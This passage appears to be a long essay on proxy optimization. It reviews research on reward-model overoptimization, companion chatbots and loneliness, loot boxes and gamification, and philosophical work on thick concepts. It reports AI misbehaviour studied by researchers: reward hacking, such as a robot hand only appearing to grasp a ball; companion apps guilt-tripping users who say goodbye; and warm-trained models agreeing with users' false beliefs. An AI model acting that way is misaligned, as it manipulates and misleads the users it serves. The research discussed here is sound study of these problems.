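AI developers already optimize a proxy for what people want. They collect people's choices between pairs of answers, train a "reward model" to predict those choices, and then train a language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured what happens when developers optimize too hard against a reward model. Asking people about every answer would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgement. They trained smaller proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices and then optimized against those proxies.

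The true score, given by the large model, rose at first and later fell as optimization continued. One way to optimize was to generate many answers and keep the one the proxy scored highest. With this method, the gain in true score closely followed the formula *d*(α − β*d*), where *d* measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's usual ones, and α and β depend on the proxy. The gain therefore peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues arrived at the formula from searches through up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

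Larger proxies and more data gave better results, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Gao and colleagues also tried penalizing the language model for moving away from its original behaviour. This worked much like stopping early, and did not measurably improve the true score at a given distance from that behaviour. They think the true score falls mainly because optimization produces answers unlike any the proxy was trained on, and they note the resemblance to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model.

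Later work found the same pattern in other settings. Some training methods learn directly from people's choices without a separate reward model, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that one of Gao and colleagues' formulas also fits these methods. Correcting for a known preference for long answers did not stop the over-optimization and may have made it worse. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the pattern as remarkably consistent across methods and model sizes.

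Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured how much additional data helps. They used a model with 70 billion parameters as a stand-in for human judgement, and trained proxies with between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Each proxy then chose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. The highest true score each proxy could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2 per cent of the variation, compared with 99.0 per cent for a plain logarithm and 57.1 per cent for a straight line.

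On either formula, extra data brings diminishing returns. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies the data by 500 but raises the square root of the logarithm by only about 40 per cent. Aouad and colleagues conclude that developers can safely optimize harder as they collect more data, but only in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of data. Their results cover how high the true score peaks, not how far it falls after the peak.

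Because both experiments used a model in place of people, neither shows what happens when people's judgements are mistaken. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. They mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball without actually grasping it. More feedback of the same kind would not have corrected it, because the people giving the feedback thought the hand had succeeded. In the same way, a companion that learns from how much its users feel it is their friend could become a more and more convincing counterfeit.

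## What have companion chatbots and social media done to friendship?

Developers usually train chatbots on people's approval of short, isolated exchanges, and companion apps also earn more from advertising, subscriptions and purchases when people stay longer. Knox, Bradford and colleagues point out in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) that the developers of XiaoIce, a companion with hundreds of millions of users, explicitly optimized it for engagement.

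These products are weak optimizers compared with the engineer's system. They can vary little beyond the style of a conversation, and a dissatisfied user can delete them. In the ten-unit example, moderate pressure lowered the companion's worth only from 5 to 4.6. Studies of today's products can show whether approval and use time have started to diverge from what people want in a friend, though any effects are likely to be small. They can't show what a much stronger optimizer would do.

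### Five versions of one chatbot

The most direct test comes from Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They made five versions of one language model, Llama-3.1-70B, ranging from cold and formal to what they call relationship-seeking. The warmest versions joked, simulated emotions, claimed to have had experiences and expressed an interest in the user.

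A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. Kirk and colleagues trained another such list, called a steering vector, that makes the model's replies more relationship-seeking when added to its internal numbers and colder when subtracted. They could adjust the warmth by multiplying the vector by anything from −1 to +1. In a preliminary study, 297 people confirmed that warmth rose steadily with this multiplier and that the replies stayed coherent.

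They then ran two trials with 3,532 adults in the UK, randomly assigning each person a version and a topic, either emotional matters or UK policy debates. In one trial, 2,026 people talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other, 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered more questions a month later.

After the first conversation, people in the month-long trial rated the warm, relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people gradually came to find the warm versions less engaging and the cold ones more engaging. They found the two equally helpful throughout. A developer who compared the versions after one conversation would have overestimated how much people would enjoy the warmth a month later.

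People grew more attached to the chatbots while enjoying them less. Each week, Kirk and colleagues measured separation distress, meaning how sad people felt when conversations ended. It was 6 points higher with the warm versions and rose by about 2 points a week across all versions, faster with the warm ones, though most of the rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose access. People also felt more connected to the warm versions and better understood by them, by 10 points, but this feeling declined every week, fastest with the warm versions. The excitement of a new human friendship often fades too, but the friends usually come to understand each other better.

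People enjoyed the moderately warm version most and became most attached to it, while the warmest version put them off. A system that maximized ratings would therefore have been moderately warm, the level at which people became most attached.

Kirk and colleagues found no discernible benefit to psychological or social health. Users of the warm and cold versions differed by 0.05 standard deviations on a combined measure of loneliness and social connection (a standard deviation measures how much people ordinarily differ). The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from −0.04 to 0.13, so a large effect in either direction is unlikely. The difference in emotional health was even smaller. The warm versions improved people's mood during a conversation, but this effect shrank over the month.

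About 23 per cent of participants came to miss the model more while liking it less, which Kirk and colleagues treat as a sign of dependence. Some people would show this pattern by chance, so the difference between the warm and cold versions of the model is better evidence. About one more person in every 20 showed the pattern with a warm version than with a cold one. This is a real downside, but the trial doesn't show that warm chatbots damage friendships. Everyone in it talked to a chatbot, so there was no comparison with a month of talking to people or to nobody.

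### Why the studies of loneliness disagree

Other researchers have found that chatbots do relieve loneliness. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) asked people to spend 15 minutes talking to a companion chatbot, talking to another person, watching YouTube or doing nothing. On a 100-point scale, loneliness fell by about 7 points for those who talked to either the chatbot or a person, and rose by about 5 for those who did nothing. The groups were small, with 54 people talking to the chatbot and 46 to a person.

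In a longer trial, 314 people talked to a companion chatbot every day for a week. They were on average 6 points less lonely after a conversation than before it. Loneliness also declined from day to day, but it declined in a control group that only answered questions too, so the chatbot probably did not cause that decline. De Freitas and colleagues then compared three chatbots built on the same model. A caring companion reduced loneliness by about 9 points and a businesslike assistant by 2, while a chatbot that could only do arithmetic, unit conversion and grammar made no difference. They conclude that the companion works mainly by making people feel heard.

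Trials that measured loneliness after weeks, instead of minutes, have been less encouraging. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes one in which 296 first-semester university students spent two weeks texting another new student, chatting with a supportive chatbot called Sam or writing a one-sentence diary entry each day. Only the students who texted each other became less lonely. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* puts the drop at about nine per cent. Chatting with Sam improved students' moods more than keeping the diary did, but it did no more to reduce loneliness. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarizes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted with a companion chatbot or played word games. The chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness, and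 the word games were more habit-forming.

| What people did | Comparison | When they reported loneliness | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talked to a companion for 15 minutes | Their own loneliness beforehand | Immediately afterwards | About 7 points lower |
| Talked to a companion daily for a week | Their own loneliness before each talk | Immediately after each talk | About 6 points lower on average |
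| Chatted with Sam for two weeks | A one-sentence diary | The day after the two weeks | No better than the diary |
| Chatted with a companion for 21 days | Word games | Over the course of the trial | No overall difference |
| Talked to a warm chatbot for four weeks | Colder versions of it | At the end of the month | No discernible difference in social health |

These results are compatible, because a conversation can make someone feel less lonely for an evening without making them less lonely a month later. The results also depend on what the companion is compared with. It compares well with 15 minutes of doing nothing, but a diary or a word game also gives people something to do.

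The effects of heavier use are harder to study, because people mostly choose how much they use a chatbot. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. On average, loneliness fell slightly, but so did time spent with other people. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so something else, such as the season, might have caused either change. Those who talked to ChatGPT longest ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, even after Fang and colleagues adjusted for their starting levels of both. Heavy use may have made people lonelier, or people whose month was going badly may have talked to it more.

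Results can even depend on the questionnaire. For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), Folk and Dunn surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four countries over a year. When people used chatbots more for company, they later reported more emotional isolation on a single question. A broader measure of social connection showed no such link, but people who felt less connected later turned to chatbots more. They call their analysis exploratory and advise against strong conclusions.

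### Time with other people

A chatbot could also harm friendship without imitating a friend, by taking up time or making other people less necessary. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, tested this by paying 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, some for two weeks and the rest, as a control group, for one day. A browser extension blocked access to the assistants.

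Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the control group. Two weeks after the experiment ended, the difference was 0.16. The two-week group also met more people in person, but their emotional state and working hours didn't detectably change. More people dropped out of the control group, and everyone knew whether they had given up AI, which may have affected their answers. Still, this is some of the best evidence that AI use can reduce human contact, because people were randomly assigned to stop using it.

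About 84 per cent of these people used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, so few were replacing a friend with a counterfeit. Some said that when they were without it, they asked family members for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues. Asking an aunt for a recipe is also an occasion to talk to her, which is lost when ChatGPT supplies the recipe. She and the user may not notice the loss, because each conversation is trivial.

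For companion apps, the evidence of displacement is weaker. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who kept up more intense or personal use had lower well-being, and spending less time with others in person statistically accounted for most of the link. The associations were small. Continued use, time with others and well-being were all measured in the same follow-up survey, so unhappy people may have withdrawn from others and then turned to the app. Another study from the same Stanford laboratory found lower well-being among the users companions are most often supposed to help, those with few social ties who sought emotional support from them, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users,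 Stanford Study Finds* (2026).

### Warmth, agreement and honesty

Real friends sometimes tell each other things they don't want to hear. This was part of the independence that the engineer's proxy left out, and training a model to be warm can reduce that independence. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had a language model make 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations warmer without changing their content. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies and tested them on general knowledge, medicine, common falsehoods and conspiracy theories.

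On average, the warm models gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often than the originals. The gap grew to 11.9 points when users said they were sad, and to 11 points when they stated a false belief along with the question. In one example, a user who feels down says they think the Earth is flat. The original model gently corrects this, while the warm model expresses sympathy and agrees.

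The warm models still did about as well as the originals on most standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so the training had not simply damaged them. When Ibrahim and colleagues instead trained three of the models on replies in a cold style, accuracy mostly held steady or improved. The warmth itself was therefore probably responsible for the drop in accuracy. The researchers don't claim that every way of making a model warm makes it less accurate, and suggest that training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as the replies of skilled therapists, might avoid this.

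Kindness and honesty also conflict between people, who tell white lies to spare each other's feelings. But someone who cares about a friend for the friend's own sake has reasons both to be kind and to correct a dangerous mistake about medicine, and can weigh them against each other. A model that has learned only to sound kind will tend to agree in the cases where a friend would object.

Users may not mind a chatbot that just agrees with them. In Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, 500 people talked to three unlabelled chatbots, one that affirmed their views, one that stayed neutral and one that challenged them. About 55 per cent most wanted to keep talking to the one that agreed with them. They tended to say that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but were no more likely than the other participants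 to say that it gave the most useful advice. A developer who relied on users' choices would select the agreeable chatbot, even if its advice were no better.

Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week trial with 1,364 people, most of whom regularly discussed personal dilemmas with a chatbot. Users of the agreeable version spent as much time with other people as users of the neutral one, but were slightly less satisfied with that time, rating it 5.51 rather than 5.70 on a seven-point scale. They also felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives. The researchers think effortless understanding raises the standard by which people judge their friends. The effect is small, and they chose dilemmas in which agreement could do harm, such as whether to end a friendship. But it suggests that a counterfeit friend could make real friendships seem worse even if people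 spend no less time on them.

### What happens when users say goodbye

Time spent on an app is a cruder proxy than approval, since people can stay in a conversation they don't enjoy. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had a language model play the user in short conversations on six popular companion apps and then say goodbye. The apps answered 37 per cent of 1,200 farewells with an emotionally manipulative message. Some messages appealed to guilt about leaving, and others hinted at something the user would miss, such as a selfie the companion had supposedly taken that day.

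In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. Anger and curiosity, not enjoyment, explained the increase. People stayed to protest or to find out what the companion had been about to tell them. The tactics also made people say they were more likely to give up the app and speak badly of it. De Freitas and colleagues present this as a risk for the companies, but it also shows that minutes of use can be a poor measure of friendship, because they count time spent out of guilt the same as time spent with someone the user was glad to see.

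A friend might also say "Before you go" because they have news or would like the other person to stay. But a friend has some reason for wanting company and some regard for the other person's wish to leave, whereas the app sends its reply whether or not there is any news.

Attachment can also make users feel responsible for the companion. Knox and colleagues quote a Replika user who knew the companion was a program but worried about what would happen to it if they could no longer talk to it, and imagined it curled up in a corner of its virtual space forever. If Helton is right that language models have no interests, the user's sincere concern could not benefit anyone. Knox and colleagues list the lack of a natural end to such relationships as one of several traits that might do harm, but they describe their account of causes and effects as speculative.

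### Social media

Unlike a companion chatbot, social media usually has a person at the other end. Its contacts are mostly not counterfeits in Helton's sense, since an old classmate who reacts to a holiday photograph can care about the person in it. The more obvious risk is that social media multiplies trivial instances of friendship, like the two neighbours who nod over a fence. De Freitas and colleagues mention researchers who similarly concluded that social media adds connections without making them good, and so might not relieve loneliness. Fang and colleagues describe a cycle in which lonely people spend more time on these platforms, compare themselves with others, fear missing out and become lonelier.

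As with chatbots, it's hard to tell from a survey whether loneliness or social media use comes first. The economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues therefore ran experiments in which people deactivated Facebook or Instagram. According to Zhao and colleagues, who later adapted the method to AI, the results show that giving up social media can increase offline social activity and improve well-being.

The deactivation experiments are evidence that social media takes up some time people would otherwise spend together, but they don't show what happens to particular friendships. Someone who deactivates an account for a few weeks may see more of the friends who live nearby and lose touch with one who lives abroad. A platform could therefore reduce the total time friends spend together and still be the only thing that keeps some friendships going. Because the people around the participants keep using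 the platform, the experiments also can't show what friendship would be like if everyone left at once.

### Relief without friendship

Most of these studies measure loneliness, which Fang and colleagues define as a subjective experience of isolation, regardless of how much contact a person actually has with others. Such a measure would therefore not detect a perfectly counterfeit friendship. A man who never learned that his friends mocked him behind his back could score very low on loneliness.

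An experiment by De Freitas and colleagues comes close to demonstrating this. They told some participants that the chatbot they would be talking to was a person. Only 37 per cent believed it, and the researchers analysed only those 32 people's answers. Their loneliness fell by about 10 points, compared with about 7 for people who really had talked to a person. The groups are too small and too selected to show that the disguised chatbot worked better. But the people who believed it was a person felt less lonely because of a companion who did not exist, which counts as a success on the questionnaire.

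Measures of time with others and of social support come closer to friendship, but they are proxies too. Natasha, for example, spent plenty of time with Ivor. It would be more informative to ask whether people have someone who would notice if they were in trouble, and whether anyone relies on them in turn. In the texting trial, Sam's messages expressed more empathy than the human partners' did, but students were more likely to respond in kind to a person. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the study, thinks chatbots may fall short because with one "you never have the chance to give something back".

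Defenders of companions can accept all this and reply that relief is worth having. De Freitas and colleagues say that companions can't feel concern for anyone, but point out that they are cheap and could reach people who live in remote areas or can't easily leave home. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) also considers them highly useful for isolated people, but warns that heavy, emotionally dependent use can displace human contact. Even Muldoon and Parke's *Cruel companionship* (2025), which argues that companion apps exploit loneliness, allows that they can offer some comfort.

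On this view, there may be no counterfeit friendship. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people on average saw the model as more of a tool than a friend, although the warm versions moved them about 14 points towards "friend" on a 100-point scale. A person who uses a chatbot as a tool for getting through a bad evening has not mistaken it for a friend. Companies do not always present chatbots as tools, though. Replika's advertisement in Apple's App Store promised to make users feel heard "because it genuinely cares about you".

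Whether the relief outweighs the drawbacks probably depends on what other company is available. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people with poorer social health found the chatbot less engaging than others did, but came away wanting more AI companionship. That is a reason for caution with lonely users, but a housebound widow with no visitors may have little human contact for a chatbot to displace. Elizabeth Dunn, the texting study's senior author, suggests that companions could be valuable for more isolated people, such as the elderly. Her participants had a campus full of other students to talk to, so their results are a poor guide to the widow's case.

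## What have commercial games and scoring systems done to play?

Makers of free-to-play games earn money from in-game purchases and from the advertisements players see each time they return. Spending and return visits are reasonable proxies for a good game, since people tend to come back to games they enjoy. But a designer can raise both without making the game more fun, just as companion apps kept users talking by making them feel guilty about leaving.

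### How a loot box works

A loot box is a virtual container that holds a random prize, and players can often buy one with real money. The prize may be a costume for the player's character or something more useful, such as a powerful weapon. Garea, Drummond and colleagues, in *Meta-Analysis of the Relationship between Problem Gambling, Excessive Gaming and Loot Box Purchasing*, describe several ways games encourage people to buy these boxes.

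A free game may suddenly become harder or impose a time restriction, then sell loot boxes that can contain a weapon to help the player. Hurka thinks good games are valuable because they are difficult, but a designer who sells a way past a difficult level has a reason to make it harder than players would like. A player who gets past it with a bought weapon may not have improved at the game.

A player who buys a loot box pays for a chance at a weapon. Psychologists call this a variable-ratio schedule, meaning that rewards come after an unpredictable number of attempts. It leads people to take up a behaviour quickly and repeat it often, and most gambling works the same way. Suppose each box costs $2 and has a 1 per cent chance of containing the weapon, however many the player has already opened. Half of all players who keep buying will have it after 69 boxes, but 13 per cent will still not have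 it after 200 boxes and $400.

Petrova (2026) reports in *Buying video game loot boxes linked to higher rates of problem gambling* that opening a loot box sets off lights and sounds, and sometimes an animation in which a rare item almost appears. A near miss in darts shows that the player's aim was almost right, but one in a random draw shows nothing, though it may still feel like progress.

Some games add time pressure by offering certain loot box prizes only at particular times, such as around Halloween. Players can sell some prizes in online marketplaces, which typically keep a small share of the price, and some developers take another share. More than 90 per cent of sellers get back less than they paid for the box.

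### Gambling machines

A slot machine offers random rewards with hardly any gameplay. In *Addiction by Design* (Princeton University Press), the anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll examines why people play such machines for so long. She draws on fifteen years of field research in Las Vegas, where she interviewed compulsive gamblers and industry executives and worked in a treatment programme for gambling addiction.

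MIT News' *Understanding gambling addiction* retells the story of one of these gamblers, Mollie, a hotel worker and mother who spent whole paychecks on video poker in two-day binges and cashed in her life insurance to keep playing. She told Schüll that she was not playing to win, but "to stay in that machine zone where nothing else matters". Another gambler was irritated when she won, because she had to sit and wait while the jackpot went up. These gamblers value money mainly because it lets them play longer. Newer machines suit them by paying out frequent small wins instead of rare large ones.

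Mollie's explanation sounds like a description of good play. Like Nguyen's striving players, she wants the activity and not the prize, and her gambling seems to have no point beyond itself, which is how Finnis described play. So the trouble can't be that she cares too much about winning. David Sudnow's account of *Breakout* left it unclear whether he would have stopped for a good reason, but Mollie had excellent reasons to stop and kept playing. Another gambler called the machine "a vacuum cleaner that sucks the life out of me", which suggests that this gambler was not glad to be playing.

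Schüll found that designers talked about increasing profits, and that nobody in the gambling industry was asking how to addict people. Only 1 to 2 per cent of Americans have a gambling disorder, but studies suggest that they can provide 30 to 60 per cent of the revenue from gambling machines. A designer who keeps the features that earn the most will therefore design largely for people who have trouble stopping, even without intending to. Schüll concentrated on compulsive gamblers, so her interviews are strong evidence of what machine gambling is like for them, but not of what it is like for most casino visitors.

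### Loot boxes and problem gambling

Garea and colleagues combined 15 studies with a total of 16,229 participants and found an average correlation of 0.26 between spending on loot boxes and symptoms of problem gambling. At that size, either one accounts for about 7 per cent of the variation in the other. The correlation varied considerably between studies, but another review, *Loot boxes, problem gambling, and problem video gaming* (2021), found almost the same average, 0.27.

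All 15 studies measured loot box spending and gambling at a single time, so they can't show whether loot boxes lead people to gamble or people with gambling problems are drawn to loot boxes. Garea and colleagues argue that either would be troubling, since in the second case games would be taking a disproportionate share of their revenue from vulnerable people.

The random prizes in loot boxes seem to matter. In a survey of 7,422 gamers, Zendle and Cairns (2018), in *Video game loot boxes are linked to problem gambling*, found that problem gambling was linked much more strongly to spending on loot boxes than to other purchases in games. By their measure, problem gambling shared 5.4 per cent of its variation with loot-box spending, compared with 0.4 per cent for the other purchases. *Problem gamblers spend less money when loot boxes are removed* reports that problem gamblers spent significantly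 less in *Heroes of the Storm* after its makers removed loot boxes, which suggests that they had not simply been careless with money in games generally. However, this result did not hold in every statistical check.

Studies that follow people over time give some evidence that loot boxes lead to gambling. According to *Teens who play video games with gambling-like elements*, a press release from the publisher Taylor & Francis, Eva Grosemans and colleagues surveyed 561 Belgian adolescents twice, a year apart. Those who had used loot boxes, prize wheels and similar features were more likely to gamble later, but those who already gambled were not more likely to take up the features. Palmer, Brooks and Clark (2025), in *A longitudinal replication study testing migration from video game loot boxes*, found that young Canadians who spent more on loot boxes were more likely to have started gambling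 six months later, while spending on direct purchases showed no such link. However, only 54 of the non-gamblers answered the second survey, and the finding relied partly on data from an earlier study. *Scrutinizing the Gateway Relationship Between Gaming and Gambling Disorder* (2025) counts two studies of adults that found a move from gaming to gambling and two that did not.

### When the score takes over

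Designers also add points, badges and streaks to activities that are not games, a practice known as gamification. Such scores can change what people are trying to do. In *Value Capture*, Nguyen (2024) describes a relative's European holiday with two old friends. The friends wouldn't go to the opera with her because it involved too few steps, and they cancelled dinners when their Fitbits showed they had not reached the day's goal. Nguyen doubts they ever decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship.

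He calls this value capture and defines it by three conditions. A person has values that are rich, subtle or still taking shape. Their surroundings present an explicit version of some value, usually simplified or numerical. That version then comes to dominate their reasoning in that part of life, without being adjusted to fit them. Value capture can be voluntary, as when people buy a Fitbit because the count will motivate them.

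Using a score does not by itself amount to value capture. Someone who wants to feel less stiff and clumsy might aim for a certain number of steps, ask after a few months whether they feel any better, and try something else if they don't. They are still judging the step count by their own idea of health. In a less obvious form of capture, people describe their values as they always did but judge their success by the score. An academic may sincerely say that she cares about wisdom and understanding while judging her articles by their citations, so asking her what she values would not reveal the change.

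When the engineer's system optimized a proxy, the people it was meant to serve still wanted what the proxy stood for and could complain. In value capture, people pursue the proxy themselves, so they may have no complaint.

Hadi Mogavi, Haq and colleagues (2022) studied the language-learning app Duolingo in *When Gamification Spoils Your Learning*, analysing more than 30,000 posts and comments from nine years of its forums and interviewing 15 users. At the time, the app put learners into random groups of 30, who competed for points each week whatever language they were studying. One user complained of dropping out of the top league after scoring "only" 800 points in a week, although the app classed 50 points a day as an extreme goal. Another practised until three in the morning and strained a wrist and shoulder. An interviewee who had spent many nights collecting points came to see "real learning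 as an obstacle to my success in gamification".

The 15 interviewees had to have misused the app's rewards to take part, and the researchers found the forum posts by searching for words such as "cheat" and "useless". The study therefore shows that capture happens, but not how often. Some of the users it quotes were not captured. They said they were there to play a game and had never expected Duolingo to make them fluent.

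Experiments on streaks come closer to isolating the effect of a score. A streak is a run of consecutive days or occasions on which someone has done something. Medical Xpress (2023) reports that the marketing researchers Jackie Silverman and Alixandra Barasch documented 101 uses of streaks, in apps from *Candy Crush Saga* to Duolingo. Silverman and Barasch (2022) ran seven studies, published in *On or Off Track*, to test whether people respond to what they have done or to the record of it.

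INSEAD Knowledge's *Consumer Streaks Are Motivating* describes one of the studies, in which everyone completed four strength exercises but some people learned that the app had not logged the fourth. When choosing another exercise, 66 per cent of those with an unbroken streak picked strength again, compared with 58 per cent of those whose streak had a gap. Both groups had done the same exercises, so the difference came from the log. Across the studies, almost half of participants were willing to do something unpleasant, such as watch an advertisement, to keep or repair a streak. Silverman and Barasch conclude that people treat keeping a streak as a goal in itself.

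This shows that a score can add a motive, but not that the new motive displaces the old one. Someone who practises Portuguese tonight only to save a streak still gets the practice. Hadi Mogavi and colleagues summarize older research on displacement, which found that competition and performance rewards can weaken people's interest in an activity, while positive feedback can strengthen it. A streak could do either, depending on whether learners take it as encouragement or as a daily obligation.

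### Hours of play and reasons for playing

If commercial design had made most play hollow, people who spent more time on commercial games might feel worse. Vuorre, Johannes and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Time spent playing video games is unlikely to impact well-being*. Because people are poor at estimating how long they play, they used publishers' records of play. They matched the records of 38,935 players of seven games, including *Animal Crossing: New Horizons* and *Gran Turismo Sport*, with up to three surveys over six weeks.

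Playing for an extra hour a day lowered later life satisfaction by an estimated 0.04 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and the true effect could easily be zero. The effect on mood was just as small, and Vuorre and colleagues calculate that the average person would have to play ten more hours a day to notice it. An earlier study of two games, *Video game play is positively correlated with well-being*, had found that people who played more had slightly higher well-being. *Perceived value of video games, but not hours played, predicts mental well-being* (Ballou, Vuorre and colleagues, 2025) used Nintendo's records for 703 American adults and found no reliable link between hours played and well-being over periods from an hour to a year, although its estimates were too imprecise to rule one out.

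People's reasons for playing predicted well-being better than how long they played. In the larger study, players whose enjoyment and interest rose by one point on a seven-point scale were later about 0.18 points more satisfied with life. Those who felt more pressure to play were about 0.11 points less satisfied, though this could be chance. In Ballou and colleagues' study, people who thought games supported their work, relationships and daily routines reported higher well-being, however much they played, but people who already feel low may be quicker to blame their games.

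These averages are reassuring about ordinary players but are weak evidence about people like Mollie. Publishers invited players to the larger study, but at most 3 per cent responded, and those who dropped out tended to feel more pressure to play. An average over thousands of people can also hide serious harm to one or two in every hundred. The surveys measured mood and satisfaction, so they would not detect the loss of a good that players no longer missed.

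There is also direct evidence that commercial games can be good for people in ways an objective list theorist would recognize. *Partnership through Play* (2025) analysed diaries in which 13 long-distance couples described 71 sessions of playing together. The sessions averaged about two hours, and 86 per cent involved cooperative games. The couples most often chose *Stardew Valley*, a relaxed farming game. A couple who spend an evening running a farm together in the game are playing by any reasonable standard, and they are also looking after their relationship.

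Most players can also quit a game. Ballou and colleagues note that people regularly switch between games to suit their mood, free time and the people they are with. Just over half of their participants had not played a Nintendo-published game in the two weeks before the survey. A dull game with a clever reward schedule has to compete with other games and with everything else people could be doing.

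### Play that people would rather stop

Gambling machines, and in some cases points and streaks, can therefore keep people at an activity they do not endorse. They may no longer be playing. Mollie chose which cards to hold, so her video poker was not fully scripted, but she described escape more than fun, and on Ridge's definition play has to be for the fun of it. Her hours at the machine were either counterfeit play or real play that had become very bad for her.

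Nothing these studies measured would decide between the two, and neither does a lack of endorsement. Someone who starts one more game of online chess at two in the morning may wish she had gone to bed, but she is still playing chess, perhaps well. If the engineer's system asked people whether they would rather stop and counted only the hours of those who said no, it would rightly leave out much of Mollie's gambling. It would also leave out the chess and count every step that John and Shelley took instead of going to the opera.

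## Can a definition exclude the hollow cases?

Asking people whether they would rather stop is a poor test of play, but the engineer may not have found the right test yet. Some philosophers suspect that no such test exists. They argue that many words people use to praise and criticise each other cannot be defined in neutral terms, and the same may be true of the goods on objective lists.

### Thick concepts

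The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* distinguishes "thin" evaluative concepts, such as good, bad, right and wrong, from "thick" ones, such as kind, selfish, tactful and cruel. Listeners learn almost nothing about what happened when someone calls an act bad, but if the speaker calls it selfish, they also learn that somebody put their own interests ahead of other people's. Bernard Williams, who introduced the label in 1985, thought that whether a thick concept applies depends on what the world is like, and that when one does apply, it usually gives people a reason to act. For example, Davis (2022) says in *Thick concepts and reasons for action* that the tactlessness of reminding a colleague that she failed her driving test is a reason not to do it.

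Friendship is probably the best candidate on the engineer's list. Debbie Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, names friendship, justice and courage among the concepts whose accounts would change dramatically if nobody could separate the evaluation in them from the description. "You're a real friend" is praise, but people can also say without contradiction that a friendship has done nothing but harm, as when two old friends keep each other drinking. "Friend" may therefore just describe a kind of relationship that is usually good.

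Knowledge and play are less clearly thick concepts. Treanor's Jones knows what his tape measure read on each pull, but calling this knowledge doesn't imply that it is worth having. An epistemologist might reply that calling a belief knowledge is a way of evaluating how well founded it is, but a well-founded belief can still be not worth having. Ridge's definition of play mentions fun but not whether the activity is worthwhile.

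Objective list theorists therefore add adjectives to the goods they list. "Genuine" excludes counterfeits and need not evaluate anything, since genuine leather can be ugly. "Important" and "worthwhile" exclude trivial instances, and they do evaluate. "Important knowledge" is more like "good knife", where one word evaluates and the other describes, than like "cruel", which seems to do both at once.

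### A rulebook for kindness

McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, argues that nobody could write down in rules what a kind person knows. He thinks a kind person would notice when somebody's rights matter more than somebody else's feelings, so kindness requires fairness. A teacher who gave a prize to a tearful student who hadn't earned it would spare the student's feelings, but on this view the teacher wouldn't be kind. Since situations can combine the concerns of any of the virtues, rules for kindness would have to cover all of them.

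McDowell expects that applying such a code mechanically would sometimes seem wrong, however carefully someone drew it up. This could happen even if they had not changed their mind, because their view was "not susceptible of capture in any universal formula" to begin with.

Most of the definitions of friendship that the engineer tried earlier included a false friend or excluded a real one, which fits this prediction. But those definitions were short, so their failure is weak evidence that a code of ten thousand pages would also fail. McDowell mostly relies on readers finding it implausible that any code would succeed.

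McDowell also tries to remove what he considers a prejudice against his view, the idea that people can only be consistent if they follow a rule that someone could state. He borrows Wittgenstein's example of a pupil who is told to keep adding 2. The pupil writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on up to 1,000, then continues with 1,004 and 1,008. Everything the pupil did up to 1,000 was compatible with either understanding or misunderstanding the instruction. McDowell concludes that even in arithmetic, people's confidence that they will go on in the same way doesn't rest on having detected a mechanism that guarantees it.

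This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that kindness must be arbitrary if it has no formula. But it can't show that kindness has no formula, because "add 2" is itself a formula. The example shows that a definition needs users who apply it as its author meant. The engineer can usually count on people to do this, but not on an optimizer.

### The outsider

In a 1981 paper, McDowell argued against non-cognitivists, who think that moral judgements express attitudes such as approval and do not state facts. Some of them explained thick words as a neutral description with an attitude attached. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* illustrates McDowell's argument with the word "chaste". If "chaste" simply described certain behaviour and added approval, an outsider who had no idea why anybody cared about chastity could learn to recognise the behaviour and predict which new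 cases the community would call chaste. McDowell finds this implausible. He thinks the outsider has to try to make sense of the community's admiration, though they don't have to share it.

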